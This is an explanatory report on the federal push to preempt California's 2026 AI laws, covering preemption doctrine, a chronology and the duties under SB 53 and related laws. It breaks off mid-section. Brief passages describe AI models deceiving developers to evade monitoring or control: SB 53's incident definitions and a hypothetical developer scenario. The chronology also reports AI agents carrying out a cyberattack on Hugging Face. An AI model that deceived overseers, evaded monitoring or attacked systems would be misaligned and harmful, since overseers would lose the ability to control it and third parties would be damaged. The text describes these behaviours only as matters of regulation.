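# Federal efforts to override California's AI laws of 2026

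## How federal law can displace state law, and how the dispute began

On 1 January 2026 several California laws on artificial intelligence took effect, including the first US state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Three weeks earlier President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (hereafter the December 2025 order), which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The administration wants a single, light national standard, while California and many other states want to keep writing their own rules. Some Republican governors and some conservatives in Trump's own movement also thought the White House's approach too broad, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

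Much of the dispute concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. Preemption is common in the United States and shapes the rules for medicines, banking, air travel and car safety, according to *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer. Supporters of broad preemption usually cite uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can try out different policies and that state lawmakers are closer to the people they govern.

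### What counts as federal law

The federal government and the states often make laws on the same subject. Article VI of the Constitution determines which prevail when they conflict. Its second paragraph, the Supremacy Clause, says that the "supreme Law of the Land" consists of the Constitution, federal laws made in accordance with it, and treaties. State judges must follow these even where their own state's constitution provides otherwise (Constitution Annotated, *Article VI*, 2022).

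Congress can displace state law by passing a statute, as long as the statute stays within the powers that the Constitution gives Congress. The National Constitution Center notes that Congress has at least some authority to bar states from regulating whole topics. A federal agency's regulations can also displace state law, but only if Congress has given the agency the power to make binding rules on the subject.

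An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, and the Supremacy Clause does not list it. A law-firm analysis published by Mondaq accordingly concludes that the December 2025 order organises the executive branch and sets priorities for lawsuits but does not itself preempt any state law. The order's text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), fits that reading. It gives directions to the attorney general, the commerce secretary and the heads of agencies, and tells two presidential advisers to draft a preempting law for Congress to consider.

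A president can affect state law much more directly when Congress has given him the power. Massachusetts once restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Congress then passed federal sanctions on Burma and let the president add to them or waive them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the federal statute displaced the Massachusetts law, partly because the state law interfered with the flexibility the statute gave the president.

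It is less certain whether policies that an agency announces without making a binding rule can preempt state law. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted in 2019 that an agency's policy can do so at all, according to Adkins and colleagues. Their separate opinion does not bind lower courts.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Congress can displace state law explicitly or by implication. Lawyers distinguish between express, field and conflict preemption, each of which requires something different of the federal statute.

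In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. The Supreme Court relied on it in 1992 to stop a state from policing airfare advertisements.

Even without an express preemption clause, field preemption applies where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest is so dominant, that states may not regulate it at all. Even a state law that agrees with federal law is then invalid. For example, Arizona made it a state crime for foreign nationals to break the federal rule on carrying registration papers. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in 2012 because only the federal government may regulate the registration of foreign nationals.

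Conflict preemption covers state laws that clash with federal law, and it takes two forms. Impossibility preemption applies when a person cannot obey both laws. In the Court's hypothetical example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. Obstacle preemption applies when obeying both laws is possible but the state law would frustrate what Congress set out to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver could not sue under state law over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately left car makers a choice among several kinds of restraint.

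In all of these cases, judges look for Congress's purpose, above all in the statute's words. They sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare. Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed over whether it applies to clauses that expressly displace state law.

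Implied preemption claims are harder to win. The Court has refused to infer field preemption merely because federal rules are detailed, and it has warned judges against searching freely for tension between state laws and federal aims. Thomas and Gorsuch would drop the obstacle test, a minority position as of 2023. This favours the states in the AI dispute, since an implied claim must be inferred from a federal scheme. Ropes & Gray (2025), a law firm, expected states to argue that Congress has no comprehensive scheme for AI and has repeatedly declined to restrict state regulation of it.

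### Floors, ceilings, moratoriums and savings clauses

When Congress legislates, it must decide how much state law to displace. Under floor preemption, a federal minimum displaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force. For example, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act overrides only state laws that are inconsistent with it, and a state law that protects consumers better does not count as inconsistent.

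Ceiling preemption displaces stricter state rules as well. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California imposed some anyway, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck them down, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both the state and federal rules.

For California, the main question is whether a federal AI safety law would be a floor, which would let the state demand more than Congress does, or a ceiling, which would not. A floor also requires someone to judge whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Congress has sometimes given that job to an agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau makes the comparison for real-estate settlements, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, makes it for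 telephone billing.

A moratorium bans states from enforcing or passing AI laws for a set number of years. Like a ceiling, it deprives strict state laws of their force, but it need not put a federal rule in their place. Under the Constitution, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court therefore upholds a preemption clause only if it can read the clause as giving rights to private parties or placing duties on them. The airline clause is worded as a command to states, but it passes this test because it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. A moratorium on AI laws would have to meet the same test.

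Most preemption bills also include a savings clause, a provision listing the state laws that the federal statute leaves in force. Some savings clauses disclaim any intent to preempt a category of state law. Others provide that a company that complies with federal law can still be liable under state law, or preserve injured people's existing remedies. How much state law a savings clause protects depends greatly on its exact wording (Duke University, 2022).

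The airbag case shows that a savings clause may not prevent preemption. Under the car safety statute's savings clause, complying with federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the body of law that judges develop through cases. The Supreme Court used the clause to read the statute's express preemption provision narrowly, but still held that the driver's claim was preempted by implication. A state AI law on a federal list of exceptions would be safer than one left off it, but could still be challenged for obstructing a federal aim.

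### The dormant Commerce Clause

Courts can also strike down a state law when there is no federal statute on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this an unwritten limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause. It bars a state from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it. A tax only on wine from other states, for example, would plainly discriminate. Undue burden is less clearly defined, which leaves more room for dispute.

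The rule is useful to an administration that has no preempting statute to rely on, and the December 2025 order lists it among the grounds for suing states. The order asserts that state AI laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders. According to Ropes & Gray, states will likely reply that a law does not violate the rule merely because it affects markets elsewhere.

### Why California matters

California has unusual weight in this dispute, though dozens of states could in principle provoke the same one. It is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to StateScoop. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power, and most of the leading ones have their headquarters in the state.

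Companies also often apply California's rules across the country. AI developers do so partly because they generally release one model in every state at once, and keeping a separate version for a single large market costs money. Disclosure laws have an even wider effect, because people in any state can read what a developer posts online. AB 2013, another of the January laws, requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data on their websites, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Officials in other states also watch California. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) noted that New York's governor was considering similar legislation when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53.

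One state's legislature can set rules for much of an industry without a vote in Congress. Defenders of SB 53 see California as filling a gap in federal law, while critics warned that mandatory compliance could drive AI development out of the state.

### Chronology, September 2025 to December 2026

The first clash came before SB 53 was law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The main events since then are these:

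- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a year after vetoing another AI bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.
- 13 October 2025: Newsom signs further AI bills, Latham & Watkins (2025) report, among them SB 243 on companion chatbots.
- November 2025: The White House floats a first version of its order, after Trump publicly backs a ban on state AI laws.
- 25 November 2025: A bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general urges Congress to keep preemption out of the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).
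- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the December 2025 order, after Congress declines to put preemption in the defence bill.
- 29 December 2025: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sues to invalidate AB 2013.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53, AB 2013 and SB 243 take effect.
- 9 January 2026: Attorney General Pam Bondi sets up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole task is to challenge state AI laws, according to Introl's *Trump's AI Preemption Executive Order Creates Constitutional Showdown with States*.
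- 10 February 2026: A watchdog's allegation that OpenAI has broken SB 53 becomes public, and the company disputes it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).
- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes a legislative framework seeking a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).
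- 9 April 2026: xAI sues Colorado's attorney general over that state's AI Act, notes Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*.
- 14 May 2026: Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signs a replacement for the act before any court has ruled on it.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release a draft bill that would displace certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
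- 1 July 2026: The FTC votes 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about the preemption of state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, with control to begin in January, notes Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, reports Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.
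- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes an outline of the FRONTIER Act, the bill she and Obernolte have introduced, that calls for floor preemption.
- December 2026: Congress has passed no statute preempting state AI laws, and xAI's case against AB 2013 has reached an appeals court, where the Open Markets Institute has joined a brief defending the law.

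## What California's laws of January 2026 require

Many of the more than 20 AI laws that Governor Newsom had signed took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *New California AI Laws*, an overview by the law firm Pillsbury. The best known are SB 53, on catastrophic risks from the largest models, AB 2013, on training data, and SB 243, on companion chatbots. These three laws mostly require companies to publish information, though SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish, and SB 243 regulates some of what a chatbot may do. None of the three requires a company to get a licence or state approval before releasing a model.

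### Which developers SB 53 covers

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, contains the full text of the act as passed.

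By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or word fragment) of training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters would cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Operations used in later work on the model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, also count.

The act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that adapts another company's frontier model with little computing of its own therefore seems to fall outside the act.

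Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
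- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The act does not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or job losses.

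### The safety framework and the release report

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company:

- draws on national and international standards and on industry best practice
- decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk
- reviews those assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
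- brings in outside assessors
- protects unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, from theft or tampering
- identifies and responds to safety incidents
- manages risks from its own internal use of models, including a model getting around oversight
- governs all this internally and keeps the framework up to date.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

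Under SB 53, each company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and the act makes those choices binding. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The rules can therefore keep up with a fast-moving technology, but a company can also reduce its legal exposure by promising less, as long as it addresses every subject on the list.

The act also requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must state the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and must give the company's website and a way for people to contact it. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps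 they took under the framework. Developers can include the report in a model card or system card, the technical document that many already publish with a model.

A large frontier developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Outsiders would otherwise know little about this risk, because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

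Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones may not make such statements about whether they are following their own framework. A false or misleading statement does not break the rule if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

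### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents to the office as well. The text in AGORA lists four kinds of incident:

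- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

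Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that companies must report before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a company's most powerful model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require a report for the theft alone. On a plain reading, it also would not require one for an AI-run cyberattack that did $50 million of damage, unless the attack also fitted another item on the list. The state will therefore probably receive few reports under this part of the act, even if less severe incidents are common. From 1 January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies.

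SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information. The act does not mention journalists among the recipients of protected reports. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

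Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update each person who makes a report every month, and brief officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

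Only the attorney general can sue over other violations, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer. The attorney general can seek the penalty when a company fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The act does not specify how to count violations, for example whether a report that is 20 days late is one violation or 20.

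The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must still publish release reports and report incidents, though the act sets no civil penalty if it fails to do so.

### Where SB 53 gives way to federal law

In case the federal government later regulates the same risks, the act lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting rules.

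If a federal agency issued guidance asking developers to report the same incidents to it within ten days, and California designated that guidance, a developer could report to the federal agency alone. A developer that chose this route and missed the federal deadline would violate SB 53. If the federal standard later became weaker, the office would have to withdraw the designation.

This clause works much like floor preemption, except that California, not a federal agency, decides whether the federal rule is strict enough. It covers only incident reporting. No similar clause lets a federal standard replace the safety framework, the release report or the whistleblower rules, so developers would still have to meet California's requirements for all three.

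Another clause provides that SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without it, but the words "to the extent" make clear that if a federal law displaces one part of the act, the others remain in force. The December 2025 order does not trigger SB 53's clause because it is only an executive order.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body, such as a defence agency. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions. Its recommendations must align with any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes. The legislature would have to amend the statute for any update to take effect.

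SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The legislature thus set a single standard within the state, although it does not want Congress to impose a single national standard on California without strong protections.

### AB 2013 and the summary of training data

AB 2013 has no threshold for size, computing power or revenue. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in California, free or paid, if the system dates from 2022 or later. A company that substantially modifies an existing system, for example by fine-tuning it, counts as a developer too. Before each release or substantial modification, the developer must post a summary of the training data on its website. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists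 twelve items for the summary, which cover:

- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how many data points they contain, for which a general range is enough, and of what types
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether they include personal information or aggregate information about consumers
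- how the developer cleaned or otherwise processed the data, and why
- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning artificial data generated to resemble real data.

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" but does not define the phrase. It is unclear, for instance, whether a developer can describe a source as "publicly available web pages" or must name the websites. The law also lacks SB 53's provision for redacting trade secrets, and xAI is challenging it in court.

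The exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is either security and integrity or operating aircraft, and systems developed for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use. The text specifies no enforcer or penalty. Enforcement would probably rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that public prosecutors can use against unlawful business practices.

### SB 243 and companion chatbots

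SB 243 applies to operators of companion chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants are exempt. According to *Adam's Law*, an analysis by two lawyers (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the definition probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

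LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a chatbot's operator to make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. An operator without such a protocol may not let the chatbot engage with users.

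An operator that knows a user is a minor has further duties. It must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, a teenager who claims to be an adult might not receive the protections. The operator must show all users a notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

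Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and damages of either their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they had in place.

California has already replaced part of SB 243 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, children will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change those limits. Larger operators will also need independent child safety audits. Public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent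 violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

SB 1119 may leave a temporary gap in protections for known minors. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it removes SB 243's special duties towards them, but most of the replacement duties do not start until 1 July 2027. The suicide protocol and the general disclosure rule stay in force throughout. The December 2025 order exempts child safety laws from the preemption proposal it calls for.

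### An example with two developers

Suppose two companies each release a general-purpose chatbot in California on 2 March 2026. Both chatbots remember earlier conversations and can act as companions. One company is a large developer that had revenue of $3 billion in 2025 and trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The other is a start-up that had revenue of $4 million and trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or 0.12% of SB 53's threshold.

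The large developer must have its safety framework online and follow it. If it commits in the framework to testing before every release whether a model can help with biological weapons, skipping those tests is a violation. By 2 March it must publish the transparency report, including the summaries of its risk assessments. It must tell its safety staff about their whistleblower rights, give them an anonymous reporting channel and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use.

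Suppose that on 10 April the company discovers that the model has been deceiving staff to get around monitoring during ordinary work, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The company has until 25 April to report this to the Office of Emergency Services. If it does not, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million.

The start-up has none of these duties, even if its model behaves in the same way. But both companies must post a training data summary under AB 2013 by 2 March. They must also meet SB 243's requirements, including the suicide protocol, and users of either chatbot can sue over violations of SB 243 that injure them.

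If the start-up later began training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would become a frontier developer. It would then have to provide the basic release report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it would not need a safety framework. If a company with large revenues controlled the start-up, those revenues would count towards the $500 million threshold, and the start-up could face the full set of duties.

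### Other laws and postponed dates

Two shorter laws also took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 489 forbids AI developers and operators from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing care or advice. The ban covers advertising and chatbots' replies, though chatbots may still discuss health. The state boards that license health professions can enforce the law.

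In lawsuits over harm involving AI, AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. If a company's AI agent wipes a customer's records, for example, the company cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It can still use other defences, such as that the agent did not cause the loss or that nobody could have foreseen it.

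SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, was due to start on the same day, but the legislature postponed it to 2 August 2026 through AB 853 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). It initially covered generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users. From August, their providers had to embed hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). Large online platforms, sites that host AI systems and device makers have until 2027 or 2028 to meet their duties.

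That version lasted less than two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, took effect at once and removed the 1-million-user threshold. A start-up with a public image generator now has to comply too. The hidden label remains compulsory and must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label, and a tool that checks for the hidden labels replaces the detection tool.

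Newsom signed several other AI bills in September 2026, nine months after the order against state AI laws. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) explains that an employer relying mainly on such a system must have a human corroborate its output. AB 1405 and SB 813 set up a state-recognised system for independent AI audits, and only Connecticut and Virginia had enacted something similar, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The Governor of California's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), says another new law requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out. A federal law that displaced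 only SB 53 would therefore leave much of California's AI regulation in place.

| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish and follow a safety framework; all frontier developers publish release reports, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation by a large frontier developer; employees can sue over retaliation | 1 January 2026 |
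| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data | None named in the statute | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators disclose that the chatbot is an AI, maintain a suicide and self-harm protocol and protect known minors | Injured people, through lawsuits | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 |
| AB 489 | AI systems may not pose as licensed health professionals | Health licensing boards | 1 January 2026 |
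| AB 316 | Defendants may not argue that an AI caused harm autonomously | Courts, in lawsuits over harm | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 942, as amended by SB 1000 | Generative AI providers embed hidden labels in images, video and audio and offer a free tool to check them | State authorities | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January; amended version from 30 September 2026 |
| SB 1119 | Companion chatbot operators determine users' ages or protect everyone as a child, assess risks and limit children's use | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July 2027 |

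## The case for a single national rule

In a November 2025 social media post, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). His AI adviser David Sacks, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Justice Department, and many investors and trade groups have argued for a single standard at greater length.

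Supporters of a single national rule argue that one large state's rule affects the whole country because companies build an AI model once and sell it everywhere. They say the cost of complying with many states' rules falls hardest on small firms, and that the resulting delays help China. They also argue that some state laws dictate what models may say or force companies to speak, and that national security is the federal government's responsibility.

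These premises apply to some state laws more than others. The December 2025 order names only Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. A draft leaked in November also criticised SB 53 as burdensome and based on speculative fears, but the signed order omits this criticism. Within days of the signing, Sacks was unsure about targeting California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025).

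The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo that set up the task force, names no state law. Attorney General Pam Bondi took her reasons from the order, mostly verbatim: American leadership in AI promotes national and economic security, companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation, and 50 regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". She left out the order's complaint about ideological bias and offered no evidence of her own. The task force is to sue on legal grounds, such as that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, so a judge could agree with all of Bondi's policy reasons and still uphold the state law.

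### One model for the whole country

Sacks set out the first premise in a post on 8 December 2025, which the conservative media watchdog MRC Free Speech America (2025) reproduced in part. He wrote that a model may be "developed in state A, trained in state B, inferenced in state C" (run there once trained) and reach users over national networks. He called this "clearly interstate commerce", of the kind the Constitution's framers meant the federal government to regulate.

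An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues on technical grounds that if one state changes how companies train models, it may change the product for everyone. Developers do not carry out a separate training run for each state, and a run can cost millions or even billions of dollars and uses data and computers from around the country.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz would let states police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the rules for building models to Congress. Otherwise, it warns, a large state such as California or Texas could set the rules for the nation, and people elsewhere would live under those rules without having voted for the legislators who wrote them. Sacks made a related argument to conservatives, saying that Republican states could do little to protect them from biased AI while Democratic states like California had the most market power.

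Supporters also cite the early internet. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* credits American leadership in digital technology to bipartisan decisions by Congress in the 1990s that spared the internet from state-by-state licensing. *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, by the campaign group Digital Liberty, compares a moratorium on state AI laws to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which restricted state taxes on the internet. Both are precedents for action by Congress, which the administration still lacks. SB 53 also does not require the kind of licensing Thierer warns about.

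Under a16z's division, SB 53 is a more natural target than Colorado's act because SB 53 regulates the companies that build models. But the technical argument concerns laws that alter training, and SB 53 does not prescribe how to train a model. A company can publish one safety framework, and one report per release, for readers in all 50 states. The technical argument would justify displacing SB 53 only if the act led companies to train models differently, delay them or withhold features nationwide. That could happen, because the act makes a company's own safety commitments binding.

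Colorado's act applied to decisions about people in Colorado, and an employer there could sometimes comply by changing how it used a system. The premise is stronger where the only way to comply was to change the underlying model, because customers in every state would then receive the changed version.

### The burden on small firms

If one state's rule governed the whole country, companies would have only one rule to follow. The complaint about 50 state regimes therefore depends on states' rules differing in ways that meeting the strictest one does not resolve.

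Supporters of a single national rule argue that the fixed costs of complying with state laws fall hardest on small firms. Suppose that understanding and meeting one state's law costs $20,000 for a company of any size. Ten such laws would cost $200,000, which is 10% of revenue for a start-up with $2 million in sales but only 0.02% for a company with $1 billion. A start-up may also have to take engineers off its product to comply. a16z argues that a patchwork of state laws may burden large platforms but can "cripple" start-ups.

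Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a Senate hearing that varying state laws give more power to large companies with the resources to comply, Roll Call (2025) reported. In *ICYMI*, Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee collected similar arguments that business groups made for the failed 2025 moratorium. The US Chamber of Commerce and local chambers wrote that a patchwork of state laws would hit small businesses hardest. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called compliance on a "paper-thin budget" a complete barrier to entry.

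SB 53 largely avoids this problem. A start-up below its computing threshold has no duties under the law, and frontier developers below its revenue threshold have lighter ones, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted.

Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 53 risked "squeezing out startups", according to the newsletter of Project Liberty, a technology policy group. That could happen indirectly if large developers passed on their costs or withheld models that startups build on, or if other states copied the act with lower thresholds or conflicting reporting rules. Otherwise, the concern about startups is a better argument against Colorado's act, which had no computing threshold and could cover a small company selling hiring software. It also fits AB 2013, which applies to generative AI developers of any size.

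Two supporters of a single national rule, Andreessen Horowitz policy officials Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), argue in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. They worry that courts will therefore miss the harm to start-ups, but the lack of data also makes that harm difficult to prove.

### The race with China

Cruz sees the race with China as a matter of political values as well as money. In a September 2025 statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he argued that how the world uses and governs AI will reflect the country that leads in developing it. He warned that if China wins, the world risks an order built on "surveillance and coercion". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who attended the signing of the December 2025 order, called the contest "pass/fail versus China", according to Bloomberg Government's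 *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

Supporters of a single national rule argue that state laws cause delay. Doug Kelly, who leads the technology-aligned American Edge Project, said in the Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) that a state-by-state system "will only slow us down". At the signing, Trump said companies had to seek approval from California, New York and other states, and argued that they needed a single source of approval instead.

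SB 53 creates no such queue, but it could still cause delay through the safety tests that a company has promised to run, or through the staff time needed for documents and incident reports. The China argument would support overriding SB 53 if this work delayed American developers enough to affect their lead, not counting time spent on tests they would have run anyway.

Colorado's act could also have affected the race by discouraging employers and other businesses from adopting AI. That would have slowed the technology's spread through the economy, even if the leading laboratories had kept their pace.

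The premise also supports light regulation more than national regulation, because a demanding federal law could delay developers as much as a state law could. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Such a law would be uniform, but its power to block a release would go well beyond SB 53.

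### Laws that dictate or compel speech

In the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump accuses states of requiring companies to build ideological bias into their models. His example is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which he says may force a model to give false results to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. If an accurate prediction affected two groups differently, the developer might have to make it less accurate to comply.

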